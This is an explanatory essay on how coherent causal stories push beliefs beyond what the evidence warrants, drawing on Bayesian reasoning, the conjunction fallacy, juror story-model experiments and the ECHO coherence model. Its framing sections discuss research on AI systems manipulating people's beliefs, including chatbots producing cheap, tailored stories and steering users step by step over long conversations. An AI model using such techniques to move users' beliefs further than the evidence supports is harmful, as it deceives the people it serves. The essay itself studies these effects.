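# Coherent causal stories and AI manipulation of human beliefs

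## When a story moves a belief further than the evidence does

A causal story links events as causes and effects in a single explanation, often through people's aims. Since the 1980s, psychologists have found that people judge a claim partly by how well it fits into such a story, and that a story can convince them when the evidence for it is thin. Chatbots now write causal stories on request, but it is still an open question whether AI systems can use them to move people's beliefs further than the evidence justifies.

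Money has gone missing from the cash box of a village sports club. Ten people had a key, the treasurer among them. A reader learns three facts:

- The treasurer bought a used car in May.
- She asked the committee to put off the yearly audit.
- She resigned in June.

This reader puts the chance that the treasurer took the money at 25%. Another reader, given the same facts as a story, puts it at 60%. In the story, the treasurer wanted a car she could not afford, so she took the money and bought one in May. She had the audit put off so that nobody would count the cash, then resigned in June before anyone could. The three facts both readers have are that she bought a car in May, had the audit put off, and resigned in June. The storyteller guessed that she could not afford the car and that she feared the audit.

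The story has more explanatory coherence than the list because some of its claims explain others and few conflict. Pennington and Hastie's story model, in which jurors build a story from the evidence and choose the verdict that matches it, rests on the same idea. The philosopher Thagard (1997) gives rules for explanatory coherence in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*. A claim coheres with whatever it explains, and claims that jointly explain something cohere with each other. Contradictory claims reduce coherence, and so, usually, do rival explanations of the same fact. Reports of observations carry some weight on their own, and an explanation loses coherence as it needs more assumptions. Under these rules, the theft and the fear of an audit support each other because together they explain the delay. An inheritance from an aunt would explain the car just as well and count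 against the theft, but the storyteller doesn't mention it.

Relying on coherence can be reasonable. Thagard defends it as a workable approximation to reasoning with probabilities, which requires many numbers that nobody has. But coherence misleads people when the more coherent story is the less probable one, and they would need those numbers to notice.

### How much belief the evidence warrants

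Warranted belief is the degree of belief that the prior probability and the evidence justify. The standard way to work it out is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability of a claim divided by the probability that it is false. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls the odds ratio rule, it comes to this:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

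The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. With ten keyholders and no other evidence, the prior probability that the treasurer took the money is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose that 6% of guilty treasurers would buy a car, delay an audit and resign, and that 2% of innocent ones would. The likelihood ratio is then 3, the odds become 3 to 9, and the warranted belief is 25%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Among 1,000 such clubs, 6 of the 100 guilty treasurers and 18 of the 900 innocent ones would do all three things, so 6 of the 24 who do them, or 25%, are guilty.

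Excess belief is the gap between the belief a person ends up with and the warranted belief. The reader who ended at 60%, when the evidence warranted 25%, has an excess belief of 35 percentage points. Moving from 10% to 60% would have required evidence with a likelihood ratio of 13.5. The three facts had a combined ratio of 3, so she treated them as four and a half times as strong as they were.

Even strong evidence can leave a claim improbable. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a randomly chosen American alive at the start of 2000 had about a 0.9% chance of dying that year. Learning that the person was 75 or older has a likelihood ratio of about 10, but it raises the probability only to 8.2%. Intuition tends to go wrong here because a story draws attention to how well a claim explains the facts and away from how improbable the claim was to begin with.

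Excess belief is hard to measure, though. A reader's final estimate means little without the prior. Someone who had good reason to start at one in three, perhaps because only three people ever used their keys, would be right to end at 60% on the same evidence. Facts can also share a cause. If the treasurer fell ill in the spring, her illness might explain both the delayed audit and the resignation, and a reader who treats these as two independent signs of guilt counts the same thing twice. Some of a story's effect can also be legitimate, because a person who had never noticed that a delayed audit bears on a theft learns something when a storyteller connects them.

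### Why added detail cannot make a story more probable

Under the conjunction rule, two claims together can never be more probable than either one alone, because whenever both are true, each is true. Suppose a claim has a probability of 0.3, and a second claim has an even chance of being true if the first one is. The probability that both are true is 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15. If a third claim has an even chance given the other two, the probability that all three are true is 0.075. New evidence can make a story more probable, but details that the storyteller merely asserts cannot, even if they make the story more coherent.

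People often break this rule. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman reported tests on more than 3,000 people. In their best-known problem, 142 undergraduates read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cared about social justice. Asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller and an active feminist, 85% picked the combination. The error was less common when students chose which statement to bet on for a chance to win $10 (56%), or when graduate students who had taken several statistics courses rated the two statements on a scale (36%). In medical cases, an average of 91% of doctors ranked a rare symptom paired with a typical one as more probable than the rare symptom alone.

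Linda's two attributes have no causal link; feminism just suits the description of her. Other problems in the series bear more directly on causal stories. In one, Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the researchers removed the link by assigning the two attributes to two unrelated men, keeping the separate probabilities unchanged, the share making this error fell to 29%.

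They also asked people to forecast events in 1983. One group judged an outcome alone, and another judged it together with a possible cause. Students judged the flood in the table below. Participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, judged the other two outcomes.

| Outcome | Added cause | Average estimate, outcome alone | Average estimate, with cause |
|---|---|---|---|
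| A North American flood that drowns over 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption drops by 30% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

Adding a motive had the same effect. Students read about a secretive businessman under police investigation and ranked the police's possible conclusions by likelihood. When one conclusion was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. When it was that he had killed the employee to stop him from talking to the police, 50% did. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive has this effect when it explains the act well, seems fairly likely on its own and would not have come to mind unprompted. A skilled storyteller supplies motives of this kind. Tversky and Kahneman give the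 example of an attorney who fills gaps in a case with guesses, which makes the case more coherent but less probable.

These results show that the judgments are inconsistent, but not how large the excess belief was. The forecasters' two averages cannot both be right, but the lower one may be the mistake. Someone who had not thought of Poland could easily have rated a diplomatic break too low, and the scenario may have reminded others of a real way for it to happen. The researchers also designed their problems to provoke the error, and they say the results do not indicate how common it is. In some settings the error was easy to prevent. In the heart attack problem, 65% of students broke the rule when they estimated percentages. That fell to 25% when students estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description, and to 11% when they also had to estimate how many were over 55.

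The psychologist Ralph Hertwig argued that some people read "bank tellers and active feminists" as meaning anyone in either group, so they would not be wrong to give it a higher estimate than "bank tellers". Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) ran joint experiments to settle the matter in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, but the results were mixed and convinced neither side. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. The Linda effect was as large with a less ambiguous wording as with the original, but a parallel problem about a man called James produced no effect.

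### Two routes to a false belief

A person can come to believe something false because somebody fed her false facts, or because she read too much into true ones.

Take false facts first. A committee member whom the reader has every reason to trust reports seeing the treasurer at the cash box late one night. If such a report is nine times as probable when the treasurer is guilty as when she is innocent, it should take the reader from 10% to 50%. Now suppose the committee member made it up. The reader's belief has moved a long way towards a falsehood, yet she has no excess belief, because she ended exactly where the evidence available to her pointed. The fault is the informant's. (Trust can be excessive too, of course. A reader who gave the same weight to an anonymous note would have overshot.)

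In the original version of the case, everything said about the car, the audit and the resignation was true. The reader who went to 60% did so because a story connected these facts. That would be an error even if the treasurer turned out to be guilty, because the reader's evidence did not support that much confidence.

A study that measures only how far beliefs moved can't distinguish the effect of invented evidence from over-reading, and the two need different remedies. Checking facts, or instructing a chatbot to use only accurate claims, addresses invented evidence but not over-reading. Teaching people to discount a good story doesn't help someone whose trusted source lies. An experimenter therefore has to verify what participants were told and record their initial beliefs. The cleanest design holds the facts constant and changes only their arrangement, as with the list and the story about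 the treasurer. Even that comparison shows only that arrangement matters. To say how much of the belief is excess, the experimenter also needs a standard for what the facts warrant, which is easy to supply in a task with known probabilities and very hard in a political argument.

### Persuasion, manipulation and AI

Persuasion can be manipulative even when all its facts are true, and honest even when some are false. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as changing minds by giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as using deception instead. Philosophers usually also count influence that bypasses a person's judgment as manipulation, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) shows that they have no agreed definition. Some accounts centre on hidden influence, others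 on pressure, and others on trickery, which Claudia Mills describes as offering someone "bad reasons, disguised as good". On that last account, a speaker who knows that his facts are weak and arranges them to look strong is manipulating his listener, even if everything he says is true. A speaker who sincerely believes his own story is not manipulating anyone, though his listener may end up with just as much excess belief.

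El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), from Google DeepMind and several universities, ran into the same difficulty when they tried to define manipulation by AI in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They divide persuasion into rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. They concede that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice, and that rational persuasion can do harm when the listener lacks an important fact. For example, a person persuaded to give a child a nutritious meal may not know of the child's allergy. Causal stories are hard to classify as one or the other because a listener can check every fact in a story but is much less likely to examine the sense that the facts fit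 together.

Manipulation refers to how someone influences a listener, and excess belief to what the listener ends up believing, so counting manipulative cues can't replace measuring beliefs. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) studied 10,101 people, most of whom discussed public policy, finance or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The number of manipulative cues the model used did not consistently predict whether it changed their minds.

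Lawyers and salespeople have long told fitted stories, but a human storyteller needs time and some knowledge of the subject and the listener. An AI system can produce a fitted explanation for any listener, on any topic, at almost no cost. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $75, compared with $100 by traditional campaign methods, including the expense of reaching people. El-Sayed and colleagues add that a chatbot can adjust its approach as the user replies and work in small steps over a long conversation, with no human reviewing most of what it writes. But Simon thinks the scarce resource is people's attention, which an AI system does not gain just by producing text at low cost, and notes that tailoring messages to people's attitudes and demographics added little in the largest experiment. Even a perfectly fitted story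 can move a belief only so far, partly because of what the listener already believes.

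## Mock murder trials: jurors decide by the story they can build

Jurors rarely hear a crime told from beginning to end. Witnesses appear one at a time, each knows only part of what happened, and the rules of evidence often keep out testimony about people's motives. The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie studied how jurors turn this evidence into a verdict. Much of their work used a real case, Commonwealth v. Johnson, in which Johnson had killed a man called Caldwell after a confrontation outside a bar. The prosecution argued that it was first-degree murder, and the defence that it was self-defence.

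### From testimony to verdict

Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, divide a juror's decision into three stages:

1. The juror builds a story. She combines the testimony with what she knows about similar events, and she expects the result to contain what stories usually contain: an event that sets things off, people's goals, their actions and the consequences. Where the testimony leaves a gap, she fills it with an inference.
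2. She learns the verdict categories. At the end of the trial, the judge explains what each verdict requires: who did it, in what state of mind, in what circumstances and by what actions.
3. She matches her story to a verdict. She may have to decide, for example, whether being "pinned against a wall" amounts to being "unable to escape", as self-defence requires. If her story does not meet every requirement of a guilty verdict beyond reasonable doubt, she should acquit.

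Jurors can misunderstand the law as well as the facts. Hastie and Pennington's *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior* gives an example from the instructions on self-defence, which require a person to "exhaust all means to avoid combat". Jurors frequently misread this to mean that the defendant should never have been at the scene, and concluded that he had lost the right to claim self-defence. But the central claim of the story model is that the story a juror builds determines her verdict, so jurors who disagree about the verdict should mostly disagree about what happened.

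A juror may build several stories and has to choose one. In 1996, Hastie and Pennington, in *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, set out what makes a story convincing:

- Coverage is how much of the evidence the story accounts for.
- Coherence has three parts. A story is consistent if it contradicts neither itself nor the evidence the juror believes. It is plausible if it matches what she knows about how things usually happen. It is complete if it has all its parts, with motives and plans to link the events.
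- Uniqueness is the absence of a good rival. If two stories are both coherent, the juror will be less confident in either.

Most of these would also matter to someone who reasoned with probabilities. A story with good coverage makes the evidence probable, plausibility is a rough stand-in for the prior, and a good rival lowers the likelihood ratio because it explains the same evidence without the crime. Completeness is the exception. When a juror supplies a missing motive, such as the guess that the treasurer feared an audit, she makes her story more complete but, by the conjunction rule, less probable.

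A story's plausibility also depends on who is listening. In 1995, a jury acquitted the former American football star O.J. Simpson of murdering his ex-wife and her friend, and the verdict divided black and white Americans. The defence argued, among other things, that a racist detective had planted evidence. Hastie and Pennington suggest that African Americans found this more plausible because they knew of more cases of police misconduct, though they call their discussion of the trial speculative. If they are right, people could have reached different conclusions from the same testimony without any excess belief, because they started with different knowledge.

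### The same evidence in a different order

The early evidence for the story model came from interviews. In *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making*, Pennington and Hastie (1986) showed a film of a murder trial to people from jury pools, who each chose a verdict without deliberating. In long interviews afterwards, these mock jurors described the evidence as a story. As the model predicts, those who chose different verdicts had built different stories but did not differ systematically in how they understood the verdict categories or applied the standard of proof. But the interviews may have encouraged people to tell stories, and a juror could have picked a verdict first and then found a story to justify it.

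Pennington and Hastie dealt with the first of these problems in a 1988 paper. According to OnFiction's *Juries and Stories* (2011), a summary of that paper, mock jurors read 119 statements from the Johnson case, gave a verdict and then took a surprise memory test. Those who had voted guilty remembered more of the statements that belonged to the prosecution's story. They also falsely remembered reading more statements that followed from that story. Those who had voted not guilty did the same with the defence's story. The jurors had apparently built these stories themselves, since nobody had asked them for one.

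These false memories make the two routes to a false belief harder to tell apart. A juror who infers too much from true testimony may later remember her inferences as testimony, and so believe false facts that nobody told her.

The memory test did not show whether the story caused the verdict. To find out, Pennington and Hastie changed how easily jurors could build each side's story while keeping the evidence constant. They played 130 college students a tape of 100 sentences summarising the Johnson trial, 50 for the prosecution followed by 50 for the defence. There were four versions of the tape, because each side's sentences came either in story order, which followed the original events, or in witness order, which followed the testimony at the real trial. The students chose between murder and not guilty. The table gives the share who chose murder.

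| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Putting the prosecution's case in story order raised the conviction rate by about 22 percentage points on average, and putting the defence's case in story order lowered it by about 26. The students also rated a side's evidence as stronger when it came in story order, and their rating of one side's evidence depended partly on the order of the other side's case.

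When both sides presented their evidence in the same kind of order, the two effects largely cancelled out, with conviction rates of 59% and 63%. The highest and lowest rates came when only one side had a clear story. Students who heard both sides in story order were more confident than the rest, whatever their verdict. Pennington and Hastie had not predicted this, and it fits poorly with the idea of uniqueness, since two good stories ought to leave a juror less sure. They took it to mean that the strength of the rival story matters. Alternatively, people who find the evidence easy to follow may feel surer of whatever they conclude.

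### What the gap in convictions shows

The order of the sentences on the tape changed neither the prior probability nor the evidence, so the warranted belief was the same for every group. Apart from chance differences between the groups, at most one of these conviction rates can be the warranted one. The highest and lowest rates are 47 percentage points apart, so at least one of them differs from the warranted rate by 23.5 points or more. Even without knowing the right verdict, we can conclude that some students were too sure of Johnson's guilt or too sure of his innocence.

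The size of the gap is uncertain because the groups were small. If the students were evenly divided, each group had about 32 people, and the margin of error on the 47-point gap is about 21 points either way. The gap also doesn't show how much the students' beliefs differed. A verdict is a yes or a no, so if many students were close to convicting, a small change in belief could have changed many verdicts.

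The experiment also doesn't show which group was furthest from the conviction rate the evidence warranted. Story order may have helped students see what the evidence implied, in which case some of those who heard witness order believed too little. But that can't justify both extreme results, because each group understood only one side clearly. The students who convicted at 78% had a clear view of the prosecution's case and a muddled view of the defence's, and those who convicted at 31% had the reverse. The 59% rate among students who heard two clear stories isn't necessarily the warranted one either, since people can read too much into two clear stories as easily as into one.

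An opening statement may have a similar effect. *The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments* (Hastie, 1999) describes an unpublished experiment in which 75% of mock jurors convicted when the opening statement had prepared them for the prosecution's story, compared with 40% when it had prepared them for the defence's. Opening statements are not evidence, so this gap too is hard to justify. Hastie also writes that a weak defence story is worse than none, but his own data give that claim little support. Conviction rates were 48% to 54% with a weak story and 42% to 45% without one, a difference that was not statistically reliable, though he cites similar results from other researchers.

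### One judgment at the end, or one after each item

Story order apparently affects verdicts by changing how jurors organise the evidence in their minds, rather than by helping them remember it. In the first of three experiments published in 1992, Pennington and Hastie again varied how easily jurors could build a story, this time comparing story order with an arrangement by legal issue. The verdicts changed, but jurors remembered the evidence equally well in every condition.

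The same experiment included evidence about the credibility of witnesses, and the impact of that evidence also depended on how easy the story was to build. This matters because a listener's main protection against false facts is to ask how far she can trust their source. Hastie and Pennington conclude that a story's consistency and plausibility sway jurors, who then give too little weight to the credibility of its sources. They advise judges to tell jurors how to assess witnesses and how to check each step from the evidence to a conclusion. When they observed four trial judges deciding two of the same cases, the judges also made sense of the evidence through stories but spent much more time on credibility. Four judges are too few to do more than suggest that training might help.

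Connor Desai and Lagnado object in *That's not the whole story* that the story model does not specify how pieces of evidence relate to parts of a story, or how jurors assess a witness's reliability. The model can therefore explain why a juror overlooks a doubtful source but cannot predict when she will do so.

In the other two 1992 experiments, Pennington and Hastie varied when people gave their judgments. When people gave a single judgment at the end of the case, their judgments fitted the story model but not Bayes' rule or a simple running total. When they gave a judgment after each block of evidence, they moved their current estimate up or down a little each time, which psychologists call anchoring and adjustment. The completeness of the story had more effect in the conditions that encouraged people to build one.

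Judging evidence item by item therefore seems to be a safeguard, because it makes people less swayed by a story's completeness, the quality of a good story that has least to do with its probability. But resisting a story does not necessarily lead to warranted belief, and later work on mock jurors suggests that judging item by item introduces an error of its own.

In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (2025), Qiao and Lagnado gave 159 people a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English mother whose convictions for killing her two baby sons were overturned in 2003. Each side had four pieces of evidence. About half the participants estimated the probability of guilt after every piece, and the rest only after each side's full set. The researchers also varied which side's evidence came first.

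Who spoke first made no reliable difference when people judged a whole set at a time, but it made a large difference when they judged piece by piece. When people judged piece by piece, their final estimate of the probability of guilt averaged 67% if the prosecution came last and 48% if the defence did, and their verdicts shifted in the same direction. By the same reasoning as in the Johnson case, at least one of these averages was wrong by 9.5 percentage points or more. These averages measure belief directly, so the difference between them isn't exaggerated by turning beliefs into yes-or-no verdicts.

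Qiao and Lagnado also asked participants how probable each piece of evidence was if the defendant was guilty and if she was innocent, and used the answers to calculate what each person should have concluded by Bayes' rule. Estimates made piece by piece came close to the calculated ones, but people who judged a whole set at a time sometimes strayed further. For example, when the defence came last, they put the probability of guilt at 50%, while the probability calculated from their own answers was 63%.

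These results seem to conflict because Bayes' rule gives the same answer in any order, but people probably rated the strength of the evidence differently depending on when they saw it. Each step was then roughly consistent with a person's own ratings, even though those ratings had shifted. A check on whether someone updates correctly will miss this kind of excess belief, because it takes her ratings of the evidence as given.

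In a second study with 93 people, Qiao and Lagnado had participants judge the first side's evidence piece by piece and the second side's all at once. The advantage of speaking last disappeared: average estimates were 61% when the prosecution went last and 55% when the defence did, which was not a reliable difference. But when the defence went last, people's estimates were again well below what their own answers implied, which was 70%.

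These studies do not overturn the 1988 result. Qiao and Lagnado varied which side spoke first, but not the order within each side's case. Pennington and Hastie kept the prosecution first and varied how well each side's sentences formed a story. The 2025 studies did not test whether piece-by-piece judgment protects people from a well-ordered story, so the evidence that it does still comes mainly from the 1992 experiments. The researchers also point out that the questions about probability may partly explain the results, because they may have made participants think harder about each piece.

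### Deliberation and the limits of the theory

The story model describes what individual jurors think before they discuss the case with each other. That discussion might expose a weak story or help a strong one spread. Lempert (1991), in *Telling Tales in Court*, thought it plausible that juries sometimes work towards a collective story, but knew of no systematic study of this.

Reardon (2008), in *Jury decision making and the Story Model*, studied the question with students and members of the local community. Participants watched a videotaped trial, wrote down what they thought had happened, deliberated for about half an hour and then gave their accounts again. Some groups went through the evidence before taking sides (evidence-driven deliberation), while others organised the discussion around the verdicts that members favoured (verdict-driven deliberation).

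Among students in verdict-driven groups, stories that favoured the prosecution were more consistent when the prosecution's case had come in story order, as one would expect from the story model. In evidence-driven groups, these stories were more consistent when the defence's case had come in story order. Among community members, both patterns were reversed. Reardon found some support for the idea that evidence order affects judgments of guilt through the consistency of stories, but a pattern that reverses between samples is a poor basis for any rule about deliberation. The reversal is also a reason for caution about the order experiment, in which all the jurors were students.

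Lawyers have raised a broader objection. Griffin (2013) argues in *Narrative, Truth, and Trial* that trials mix storytelling with other ways of finding facts. In her view, jurors get their hypotheses from stories, but then compare them and ask which version of events was more likely to have produced the evidence. During deliberation, they also have to defend their first impressions with reasons that other jurors can challenge.

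Griffin's main example shows why the comparison is hard. Julie Jensen died of poisoning in Wisconsin in 1998. She had left a sealed letter with a neighbour naming her husband Mark as the first suspect if anything happened to her. The prosecution argued that she wrote it in fear and that her husband then killed her. The defence argued that she was depressed, killed herself and wrote the letter to frame him for murder because he had had an affair. Both accounts explain the letter. The jury convicted Mark Jensen in 2008 after 32 hours of deliberation, and one juror called the letter a "clear road map". Griffin asks how the jurors worked out what the facts meant, even if every fact they heard was true. Comparing how well the two stories explain the letter gives only the likelihood ratio, not how probable each story was to begin with.

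There is some evidence that jurors mix the two kinds of reasoning. Hastie asked 20 students to think aloud about whether a company should pay punitive damages, in cases such as a sunken boat or an assault in a poorly guarded shopping mall. Fifteen relied mainly on a story, and those who held the company liable most often explained the events by corporate greed. Only three organised their thinking around the legal requirements, and only one student considered all of them. Yet seven used their stories to test whether the company had caused the harm, which the judge's instructions had not mentioned, by imagining what would have happened if it had acted differently, for instance by hiring more guards.

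Defenders of the story model can accept all this. Griffin quotes the legal scholar David Sklansky, who points out that nothing in the model requires jurors' reasoning to be "entirely nonlinear or unconscious". Hastie and Pennington do not claim that every juror follows all the stages, and they acknowledge that they mostly studied ordinary criminal cases and avoided extremely violent or racially charged ones. These concessions are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to refute, because it fits almost any mixture of storytelling and analysis. The order effect does not depend on that argument. Whatever analysis the students in the Johnson experiment did, the side with the clearer story still had an advantage.

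In *Thin empirics*, the legal scholar and psychologist Dan Simon (2019) thinks the story model is too narrow to support a general theory of how courts find facts. He gives more weight to the finding that people who judge evidence as a whole also distort the separate pieces, and so overlook doubts that should have counted.

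## A mock libel case: conclusions that reshape the evidence

Dan Simon had produced some of the evidence for that distortion himself, with the psychologist Keith Holyoak. In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction* (Holyoak and Simon, 1999), they asked students in California to judge an invented lawsuit, Quest v. Smith. Quest is a software company in financial trouble. Jack Smith, a dissatisfied shareholder, posts a gloomy message about it on an online bulletin board for investors. The share price collapses, and Quest goes bankrupt. It then emerges that Quest had been secretly developing a product that might have saved it. Quest sues Smith for libel, and the two sides disagree on six points.

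| Point | Quest's argument | Smith's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | The message was unfounded | It was well founded |
| Cause | The message ruined the company | Bad management ruined it |
| Motive | Smith was vindictive | He wanted to protect other investors |
| Company rule | He had to notify the management first and did not | He complied with the rule |
| Speech | Society should regulate speech on the Internet | Society benefits from free speech there |
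| Analogy | The Internet is like a newspaper, which libel law covers | It is like a telephone system, which libel law does not cover |

### Ratings before and after the verdict

Before they heard of the case, 54 students rated the substance of these arguments from −5 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), as separate questions about unconnected companies, people and policies. A few minutes later they read the case, gave a verdict and rated the arguments again. Holyoak and Simon converted the answers so that positive scores favour Quest.

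The main analysis covers 48 students, of whom 26 found for Quest and 22 for Smith. Although they split almost evenly, 75% rated their confidence at one of the top two levels on a five-point scale. Before reading the case, the students who later found for Quest had an average score of 0.37, and those who later found for Smith averaged −0.20. Afterwards the averages were 1.42 and −1.56, so the gap grew from about 0.6 points to about 3.

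Some gap after the verdict is unavoidable, because students who find an argument persuasive will both rate it highly and vote for the side it supports. Better evidence of a coherence shift is that the students' views on separate points became correlated. Of the 21 correlations among the six points and the verdict, Holyoak and Simon found that only 2 were reliably positive before the students read the case, and 20 were afterwards. For example, a student who now thought the Internet resembled a newspaper was also likely to think that Smith's message was unfounded, although neither claim implies the other. Students who liked one of the two analogies were at first, if anything, slightly more likely to like the other (a correlation of 0.28), but by the end they tended to reject it (−0.65).

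People might do this only to justify a verdict they have already given. To test that, Holyoak and Simon told 30 of the students to wait to give a verdict until another judge had ruled in a related case. While they waited, the students stated which way they were leaning and rated the arguments. The other ruling never came. Among those who kept to their leaning, the ratings had already moved about as far as they would by the final verdict. Some students may have privately decided when they stated a leaning, but not all had, because 6 of the 30 later changed sides without learning anything new. The researchers concluded that growing coherence helps produce a decision.

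### How far one changed fact spreads

In their third experiment, Holyoak and Simon randomly assigned 64 students to read one of two versions of the case that differed in one part, because comparing students by the verdict they chose cannot show what caused what. Half read that Smith had a history of constructively criticising the companies he invested in, and half read that he had a history of harming and libelling them. Only 28% of those who read the favourable history found for Quest, compared with 78% of those who read the unfavourable one.

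Smith's past bears on his motive, but the two groups' scores on the other points shifted too. Their average scores on these points were almost the same at the start, at 0.01 for the good Smith and −0.27 for the bad one, and ended at −0.71 and 0.93. Simon and colleagues (2004) later wrote that the shift reached inferences that had little or nothing to do with the changed one.

That description somewhat overstates the data. Someone who has libelled companies before is more likely to have posted an unfounded message this time, so readers could reasonably let Smith's past affect whether they believe the message, and perhaps whether they think it caused the collapse. His past has no bearing on whether the Internet resembles a newspaper or whether the state should regulate it. On those two points, the differences between the groups went in the expected direction but were not statistically reliable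 on their own. Holyoak and Simon found that a statistical model of spreading coherence fitted the results better than a model of general loss of trust in Smith, but with 64 people and 11 variables, that comparison is weak evidence.

The researchers also tested whether the effect spread to a second case, in which an Internet company and its employees disputed a bonus. One issue was whether the company was more like the local newspaper or telephone company. Smith's character had no reliable effect on who won the second case. It had a small effect on whether students credited the firm's profits to its staff or its new computers, but that result barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The experiments give good evidence that people bring related arguments into line with a conclusion, and weaker evidence that they do the same with unrelated ones.

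### How ECHO turns coherence into a calculation

Thagard's rules for explanatory coherence offer an explanation of how a conclusion can change the evidence for it. He built them into a computer program called ECHO, which works as follows:

1. Every claim, whether a hypothesis or a piece of evidence, becomes a node in a network. Its activation can range from −1 (rejected) to 1 (accepted) and usually starts at 0.
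2. If a hypothesis explains a claim, the program puts a positive link between them, with a default weight of 0.04. The link is weaker if the explanation needs several hypotheses.
3. If two claims contradict each other, or compete to explain the same thing, the program puts a negative link between them, with a weight of −0.06.
4. Each piece of evidence also has a positive link to a special node whose activation is always 1. This gives observations some credibility of their own.
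5. In each round, the program works out every node's net input by multiplying each neighbour's activation by the weight of the link and adding up the results. It then updates all the activations at once and repeats the process until they settle.

The update rule has two forms:

if the net input is positive: new activation = 0.95 × old activation + net input × (1 − old activation)

if the net input is negative: new activation = 0.95 × old activation + net input × (old activation + 1)

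The factor of 0.95 makes an activation fade by 5% a round unless its neighbours sustain it, and the brackets limit it to between −1 and 1. Every link works in both directions, so a hypothesis both affects its evidence and is affected by it.

Suppose that either the sports club's treasurer or its caretaker took the money, but not both. The treasurer's guilt would explain why she had the audit delayed and why she resigned. The caretaker's guilt would explain why a neighbour reported seeing him leave the clubhouse with a bag on the night of the theft. The network has two hypotheses, three pieces of evidence, three explanatory links and one contradiction. All the positive links have a weight of 0.04.

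In the first round, the activation of each piece of evidence rises to 0.04. In the second, the treasurer hypothesis rises to 0.0032 and the caretaker hypothesis to 0.0016, because the treasurer hypothesis explains two facts and the caretaker hypothesis only one. From then on, each hypothesis lowers the other's activation, and the treasurer hypothesis has the stronger effect because it is more active. Once the treasurer hypothesis is more than two thirds as active as the neighbour's report, the caretaker hypothesis has a negative net input. Its activation then falls below zero, which lowers the report's activation too. The table shows where the activations settle, and where they would settle if nobody had suspected the treasurer.

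| Claim | Both suspects | Caretaker only |
|---|---|---|
| The treasurer took the money | 0.55 | not included |
| The caretaker took the money | −0.26 | 0.29 |
| She had the audit delayed | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| She resigned | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| The neighbour saw the caretaker with a bag | 0.37 | 0.51 |

The neighbour's report falls from 0.51 to 0.37, although there is no new evidence about the neighbour's eyesight or honesty. Under the update rule, a node with a positive net input settles at that input divided by the input plus 0.05. The report's net input is 0.04 × 1 from the special node plus 0.04 × (−0.26) from the caretaker hypothesis, or 0.0296, so it settles at 0.37.

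Part of this fall can be reasonable. If other evidence makes the treasurer's guilt more likely, the neighbour is also more likely to have been mistaken. But the report's likelihood ratio should stay the same, because it depends on how probable such a report is under each hypothesis, not on which hypothesis is more likely. Readers count the evidence against the treasurer twice if they discount the report because the treasurer is probably guilty, and then become surer of the treasurer's guilt because the report against the caretaker is weak. ECHO gives each claim a single number, so it cannot separate the reasonable revision from the double counting. The ratings in Quest v. Smith have the same weakness, since most were ratings of whether a claim was true.

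ECHO's activations are not probabilities, either. In this example, ECHO favours the treasurer's guilt because it explains two facts and the caretaker's explains one. If the neighbour's report were much stronger evidence than a resignation, it could be more reasonable to believe that the caretaker is guilty, but the default weights don't reflect that difference in strength. A probabilistic network could reflect it, but would need far more numbers. Thagard's largest network, which models the case for Copernicus against Ptolemy, has 143 claims. He calculates that a probabilistic version would need 45,348 conditional probabilities, of which ECHO's links could supply only 469.

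Holyoak and Simon used a variant of ECHO to simulate a student in Quest v. Smith. They gave the simulated student weak, mixed opinions, including a slightly stronger dislike of Internet regulation. Once the case had linked the arguments to the two verdicts, the network settled firmly on Smith, with an activation of 0.92, accepted all his arguments and rejected all of Quest's. Similarly, the real students' initial view of Internet regulation was the only answer that reliably predicted their verdict in the first experiment, averaging 1.96 among future Quest supporters and −1.09 among future Smith supporters. The simulation shows that a small leaning can grow into a one-sided view of a whole case without new evidence. It does not show that people's minds work this way, because the researchers chose the links and did not try to match the size of the students' shifts.

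### A theft with a known answer

*Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017; published in a journal in 2020) used a case that has a correct answer, unlike Quest v. Smith, where nobody can say which verdict is warranted. A company accuses an employee, Hans H., of stealing money from its safe. Few people knew the access code, a confident witness reported seeing him there, and a car of the same uncommon type he drove was at the scene. But someone saw him soon afterwards in a place that was hard to reach in that time. An earlier calculation by two of the researchers put the probability of his guilt, given all the evidence, at more than 99.9%.

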